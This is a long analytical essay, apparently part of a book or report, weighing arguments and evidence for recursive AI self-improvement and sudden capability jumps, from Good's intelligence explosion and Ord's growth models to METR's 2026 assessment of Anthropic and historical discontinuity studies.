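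One good reply from defenders of the argument from computing power is that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold a year for recent models. A millionfold increase takes ten years if training compute alone grows fourfold a year, but six years if effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. Better algorithms therefore bring each improvement sooner, but they don't change how much improvement a millionfold increase produces.

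The stronger reply is that a small fall in average error can hide a large gain in usefulness. Suppose a text of a million words contains the answers to 1,000 sums. A model that can't do arithmetic has an error of 6 bits on each answer, and learning arithmetic cuts that to nearly zero. This lowers the average error over the whole text by 0.006 bits per word, which hardly shows on a chart, even though the model can now do someone's accounts.

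This reply shows that slow progress in prediction need not mean slow progress in ability, but it doesn't establish how many useful skills the next tenfold increase in compute will bring. Time horizons have lately grown about as fast as effective compute, so Kurzweil's proportion is roughly right for this one measured capability, though the match may be a coincidence.

### Good's intelligence explosion

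I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the argument from self-improvement feedback in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument doesn't depend on the price of chips. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) and points out that Good's argument assumes a process that can repeat, with each AI building a better successor.

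The argument needs more premises than Good stated.

1. People can build AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That AI can design a better one, and so can each of its successors.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
4. The generations follow each other quickly, and keep doing so.
5. Therefore machine intelligence grows exponentially or faster.

The philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). To support the claim that people can build such AI, he pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Engineers do understand things, so they should be able to match it, probably sooner. The feedback can start long before AI surpasses its designers, which weakens the objection that evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years. Ord uses the term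 "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all the work and AI only helps.

A machine of human intelligence might not be able to design a better one. Parents produce children of human intelligence without knowing how to produce anything smarter. Chalmers's argument therefore requires that people create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, and neither is copying a brain exactly. Training language models is extendible, since developers have repeatedly made better models by improving the same basic method.

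Even if each machine designs a better one, intelligence may not explode. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine surpasses the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the original designers. Chalmers ruled this out with his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If every machine is instead 10% better than the last, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as good as the designers.

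Chalmers thought the gains might be even larger than proportionate. He argued that Turing was only modestly more able than an average person on some measures, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing comparable. But Turing had the same brain size and schooling as many contemporaries, and earlier work in logic had made his discovery possible in the 1930s. The example shows that a small gain in ability can have a large effect once, while the thesis holds only if this happens at every step.

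### The feedback equation

Most mathematical models of this process, Ord writes, use the equation

dA/dt = cA^r.

In the equation dA/dt = cAʳ, *A* is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* determines how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If *r* = 0, better AI doesn't improve any faster, and growth is linear. If *r* = 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic.

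The table gives the result with c = 1 and A = 1 at the start.

| | t = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| r = 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

At t = 0.5 the three curves are still close together. By t = 1.9, ability with r = 1.5 is about 60 times as high as with r = 1 and more than 100 times as high as with r = 0.5. For r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

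It is very hard to tell from the early part alone which curve growth is following. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on how *A* affects its own growth at every level, including levels nobody has reached. If monthly growth rates rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, growth would be superexponential but would never reach infinity.

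The value of *r* also depends on the scale chosen for ability. But Ord shows that if two scales are related so that one measure can't grow without limit unless the other does too, then ability that becomes infinite at a finite time on one scale also does so on the other. For r = 1.5, the natural logarithm of *A* is only 6 at t = 1.9, but it still becomes infinite at t = 2.

Some measures fail that condition. Engineers rate machines by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. The same machine's reliability, expressed as a percentage, is only 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon resembles the average time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks like METR's perfectly at any length, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

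### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim that growth could be this fast for this long is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. His main reason for doubt is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more work. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research works the same way, each generation of AI may be smarter than the last and still make less progress.

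Economists have an equation for this, which Ord takes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. λ is less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. β is greater than 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and any positive β, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad expects.

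AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on computers. If *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, then doubling *A* allows a company to run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Replacing *L* by *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power available for research, gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

If *C* is constant, this is the feedback equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

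In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in step with the chips, their number would have doubled about 21 times when only about four doublings were needed. Chip research did have diminishing returns, but they were far too weak to stop such a loop.

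This reply works only if nothing else holds research back. Chip companies also need factories, which can't be copied the way software can. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and *C* stays fixed in the model unless someone builds more data centres. Thorstad discusses such bottlenecks and argues that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Ord also notes that a model in which *A* stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and doesn't show that any single AI becomes more intelligent.

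Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear improvement, for instance in chess. But a linear increase in Elo rating is an exponential increase in the odds of winning. Ord says that papers presenting chess as merely linear progress are a source of confusion in the field. Thorstad's argument that research is getting harder doesn't depend on the chess example, and it remains the best reason to doubt that *r* stays above 1 for long.

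### The time each round takes

Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist who first described hyperbolic growth in AI, gave a simple version of the argument in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the work of designing them. After one doubling, the AI designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years in total, after which the speed is infinite.

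The explosion comes entirely from the shrinking intervals. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how fast they have to shrink. If the first generation of machines takes two years and the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast, the intervals are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29, but the total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. If the *n*th generation is *n* squared times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

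Ord's paper builds on the feedback equation, which treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, AI has to design a change and developers have to train a model with it before the new model can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

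With r = 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. If ability instead grows in rounds that each take one full unit of time and add A², the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at any date, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if it grows without limit over successive generations and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even one second, there is no finite-date singularity, however much each generation achieves.

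In the continuous equation with a fixed *r*, every superexponential curve is also hyperbolic, so anyone who found *r* above 1 would have to predict a singularity. If each round of improvement takes time, superexponential growth normally never reaches infinity. Kurzweil had reached a similar view with a version of the equation in which the speed of improvement is proportional to A · log A, which makes growth "doubly exponential" but never infinite. He preferred this version because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

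Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can fall close to zero. Changing the software that directs a model can take seconds, but such changes are a small part of what makes AI better. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, he expects growth to start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then become superexponential while AI shortens the generations. Once they can get no shorter, growth would return to an exponential, much faster than the first, and finally level off as a logistic curve.

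The result matters more for theory than for safety. In the example above, ability rises more than three-millionfold in five rounds, which would take five months if each round took a month. Ord makes the same point with a milder case. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further speedup, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure self-improvement feedback. METR asked whether the company's AI was improving faster than before and how much of the change came from AI itself.

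Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. For eleven weeks from August to October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

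The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for models the company hasn't released. METR estimated that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Combining this with evidence it could not publish, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice the historical rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

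The original index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If the AECI does too, doubling the points gained per year squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute. A pace that used to match tenfold growth a year would now match hundredfold growth.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, and they shortened their forecasts largely because of it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, write that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That was the most obvious alternative explanation, but others remain, such as better training methods devised by people.

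The same report says AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. So far, then, AI has sped up human researchers without replacing them, and Ord's definition includes this early form of feedback.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

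Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues give growth rates at which training compute doubles twice a year and algorithms add about 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.6 doublings a year. If compute kept growing at the same rate, raising the total to 7.2 would take 5.2 doublings from algorithms, about 3.3 times the old rate. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's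 result.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To double or triple the speed with the same compute, researchers must do four to nine times as much work. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is Thorstad's point about diminishing returns, and here it increases the implied contribution of AI.

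She pictures each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But METR (2026) had earlier found a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Evidence from code is no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Doubling researchers' output would be far too little to double overall progress in Cotra's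 model, but Kwa's figure is a lower bound from several months earlier, so the two don't strictly conflict.

### Doubts about the assessment

Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, which bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but Mowshowitz regrets that the company redacted the analysis behind that finding.

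METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. A METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had incentives both to understate and to overstate its progress. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.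 The private figures therefore support the published estimate, but they come from the same company, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

A more serious doubt concerns the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were still poor. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models a year later.

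Epoch AI lends this some support. In April 2026 it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's estimate also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR said the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

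Although METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, it claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. That claim is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began, but METR's reasons for it are redacted.

The shape of the chart is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it and found that the data fit a jump in ability when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone would not fit, because the scores of later internal models keep rising faster than the old trend. If the larger models account for part of the gain, the lasting increase in pace is smaller than METR's figure of 1.9 times.

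Finally, the AECI covers tasks with clear goals that a computer or language model can grade. METR says the AECI's connection to wider ability is uncertain. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. For the feedback loop to run without people, AI would also have to speed up work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research direction.

Even if AI did double the pace, one doubling doesn't show a feedback loop. A new tool can make researchers twice as fast once and never speed them up again. With feedback, the pace would rise again each time researchers began using a better model. nostalgebraist reads the public scores as showing that Anthropic's trend was roughly straight before the break and has been roughly straight since. Strong feedback should make the later stretch curve upwards, but a year of sparse and noisy scores is too little to tell a gentle curve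 from a straight line.

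## What counts as a sudden breakthrough

A breakthrough is supposed to come all at once, whereas self-improvement feedback would speed up AI over many generations of models. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, measures suddenness by comparing each new record with the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure rose by 2 units a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. At the old rate, the last 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the new record came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures its size by how many years early the record came.

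Jumps in bridges, explosives and AI can all be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, but this makes jumps look biggest in fields that were moving slowly. Explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight in the thousand years before 1945. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counted as about 7,000 years of progress. In AI, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 145,000-fold in ten years, so even a jump worth a few months of progress is large in absolute terms.

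### AI Impacts' study of past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends for sudden jumps. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for steep graphs. For each new record, they worked out the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential. They counted a jump as substantial if it was at least 10 years ahead of that trend, and as large if it was at least 100 years ahead.

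Many trends were too noisy or sparse for anyone to predict the next data point. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and labelled it robust if it did. The study found 88 substantial jumps from 63 events, and 39 of the jumps were large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
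| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables | 1858 and 1866 | time to send a short message | over a week to hours or less |
| SS *Great Eastern* | late 1850s | size of ships | about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude | about 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | about four times the fastest liner |
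| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | nearly twice the old record |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per weight | about 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | warmest superconductor | about 30 to over 90 kelvins |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found a large, robust jump in about a third of the trends it covered. That share is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. Although a trend had an average of one such jump per thousand years, Grace calculates that these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the trends.

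Trends in narrow product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, while other trends averaged 0.7. Designers can push one feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice others. Isambard Kingdom Brunel did this with the *Great Eastern*, a ship that was too big for the available repair docks and lost money for years. If AI works the same way, single capabilities should jump more often than model quality does.

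### Jumps, bends and thresholds

Growth that continues an existing trend is not a discontinuity, however fast it is. For example, a time horizon that grows tenfold two years in a row has not jumped in the second year. The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which trend is assumed. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

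Progress can also speed up without a jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This could happen without any single model scoring far above the trend. But jumps and sharp changes in growth rate often occur together. Growth changed pace sharply in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace thinks a jump may therefore be a warning that more fast progress is coming, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

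Some jumps happen because steady progress crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but could cover only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then gradually gained speed and range. By the time they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, they were several times as fast as ships, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped in one day after 16 years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes. Someone who had followed their speed and range could have predicted the jump.

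Public surprise is an even less reliable sign of a sudden breakthrough. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which were falling fastest slightly before doctors used it widely. The best chess programs' ratings never jumped ten years or more ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov. The match made headlines because a computer had passed the best human, which steadily improving programs would eventually do. AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

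### How steady progress can look sudden

If a task needs 500 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is 61%. An observer who saw only finished tasks would think the model had gone from incompetent to competent, even though its accuracy on each step rose by less than one percentage point.

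The next table follows a model whose error rate per step halves in every period.

| Error rate per step | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Success on a 500-step task | 0% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% |

Both rows show the same steady progress. Progress on the short task seems to be ending just as the long task becomes achievable.

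Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length, in steps, of a task that a model completes half the time. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as long. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never recovers from an error.

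Their experiments show that the first assumption fails for real models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group was getting fewer than half of its runs right. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but recent models that reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one go, while its nearest competitor could execute 432.

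Learning to recover from errors can make progress on long tasks even more abrupt. If a model errs on one step in a hundred but learns to catch nine of every ten errors, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. That one change would raise its success rate on the 500-step task from under 1% to 61%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Around 2022, language models seemed to gain new abilities abruptly as developers made them bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models had and smaller ones did not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. People worried that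 dangerous abilities might appear with as little warning.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of this, because a test that accepts only a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since abilities also emerged on tests where the model picks one of several options.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring was the main cause of apparent sudden jumps in ability. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As *p* rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, the score goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also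 found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated) argues that this went too far. It calls counting wrong digits an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. It also describes several studies in which jumps remained even when the scoring gave partial credit.

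Later experiments suggest that luck in training plays a large part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when researchers trained the same small model many times from different random starting points, the runs at many sizes split into a group that learned the task well and a group that did badly. Berti and colleagues explain that the chance of a run succeeding rose smoothly with size. Anyone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either sudden or gradual improvement.

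*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models. Each appeared when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. Copying those learned patterns into a snapshot from just before the change gave the earlier model most of the ability. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes inside the model and not products of how it is scored.

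Average performance changes much more smoothly. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis of thousands of public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites another analysis, in which the prediction error of 31 models correlated at about −0.95 with their benchmark scores. A single skill can appear suddenly in one training run, but overall model quality would jump only if many skills appeared at once.

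### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that its capability index, the AECI, had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one placed the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gets its title by applying the highest ratio to the two months since Opus 4.6. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gives about six months of progress instead, which is also the estimate in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

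Subtracting the two months that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of four to seven months. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 implies about five, because it puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year.

The underlying measure jumped, but by about a twentieth of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires. The size of the jump is uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. According to Todd, outside estimates put the model about on trend on Epoch AI's public index, which includes other companies' models. Part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

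The jump was larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit software weaknesses, and it is less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding them. The number of serious weaknesses that 21 organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations looking for them.

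*How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. A modest gain in reliability could produce this kind of breakthrough. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and every step is independent, its chance of completing all 32 steps at least once in ten attempts rises from about 29% to 88%.

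Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. It was the next release in an existing line of models. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times as large. If so, a one-off increase in size could explain the jump. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers and said AI had given them no significant help. Neither explanation requires a lasting change of pace, but in METR's later data, Anthropic's internal models continue to improve faster than the old trend. Mythos Preview may therefore have been both a one-off jump and the start of a faster trend.

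### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, like simple video games, whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of about 30 points came from the setup.

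AI Impacts does not calculate a discontinuity for a point with fewer than two earlier points, because there is no trend to compare it with. A benchmark that was new in March also lacks an earlier trend. The rise to 70.3% could also have been steady on another scale, such as the odds of success. Odds that start at 1 to 99 and double every month give a score of 72% after eight months.

This is extremely fast progress, whether sudden or gradual. But designers of a new benchmark choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero even if the relevant abilities have been improving for years. The climb from under 1% is better evidence that models crossed the benchmark's range of difficulty than that their general ability jumped.

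### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in one day, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

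A proof is all or nothing, so these results could arrive close together even if the underlying ability grew steadily. Open problems in mathematics have accumulated over centuries because people tried and failed to solve them. A model slightly worse than the best mathematicians therefore solves almost none of them, while one that is slightly better in some useful respect could solve many. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on roughly 9%. Releasing the results on a single date made the change look even more abrupt.

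Nobody has a long-running measure of AI's ability at research mathematics that could show whether it jumped, but one can apply AI Impacts' method to a numerical record, such as the highest known rank of an elliptic curve. The rank measures how rich the curve's rational solutions are. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026. At the 2006–2024 rate of one step in 18 years, three more steps would take 54 years, so the new record came about 52 years early. But the record stood at 24 in 2000, and at the average rate from 2000 to 2024, the new record came only about 12 years early. Either way, the jump is substantial, though the trend is too uneven for it to be clearly robust.

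### One abrupt leap or fast continuous change

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated on their shared blog whether AI would take off in a single leap. Yudkowsky thought that one project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly, perhaps in weeks or even hours. He based this partly on the feedback from an AI improving itself and partly on evolution, since humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his suggestion that general intelligence may be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

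Hanson replied that powerful technologies come from many small innovations, which firms copy, buy and combine, so no project would get far ahead of the rest of the world by finding one missing piece. But he expected that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow enormously faster, as farming and industry had done.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the continuous view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy. He thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, so large gains were available quickly once it began to favour the relevant skills. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, which leaves fewer easy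 gains for one project to make all at once.

Yudkowsky thinks AI's effect on the economy could remain modest almost until the leap, and that the leading project could pull away from all the others. Hanson would instead expect many firms to remain close together and depend on one another's work. Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so people would see several years of obvious economic change before the fastest phase.

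The record so far favours continuous change. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet jumped ten years ahead of trend, and Mythos Preview was only months ahead. This is limited evidence against Yudkowsky, because he expects a leap at a level of ability that AI may not have reached, and his view allows for steady progress below that level. Four years of 19% growth before any such leap would be much harder for him to explain.

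## Predictions of human-level machines from 1950 to 2012

Economists already measure world output, so people will be able to check whether Christiano's prediction about it came true. Earlier predictions about AI were often less definite. Muehlhauser recounts a 1961 panel discussion at which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said he would bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

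To be scored, a prediction must give an achievement, a date and a test of whether the achievement has happened. Minsky's bet had no date, so he could win it but never lose it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mentions a prediction that dated an AI "Omega point" to 2040, but readers have to study the original paper closely to work out what would count as one.

### Turing's five-minute test

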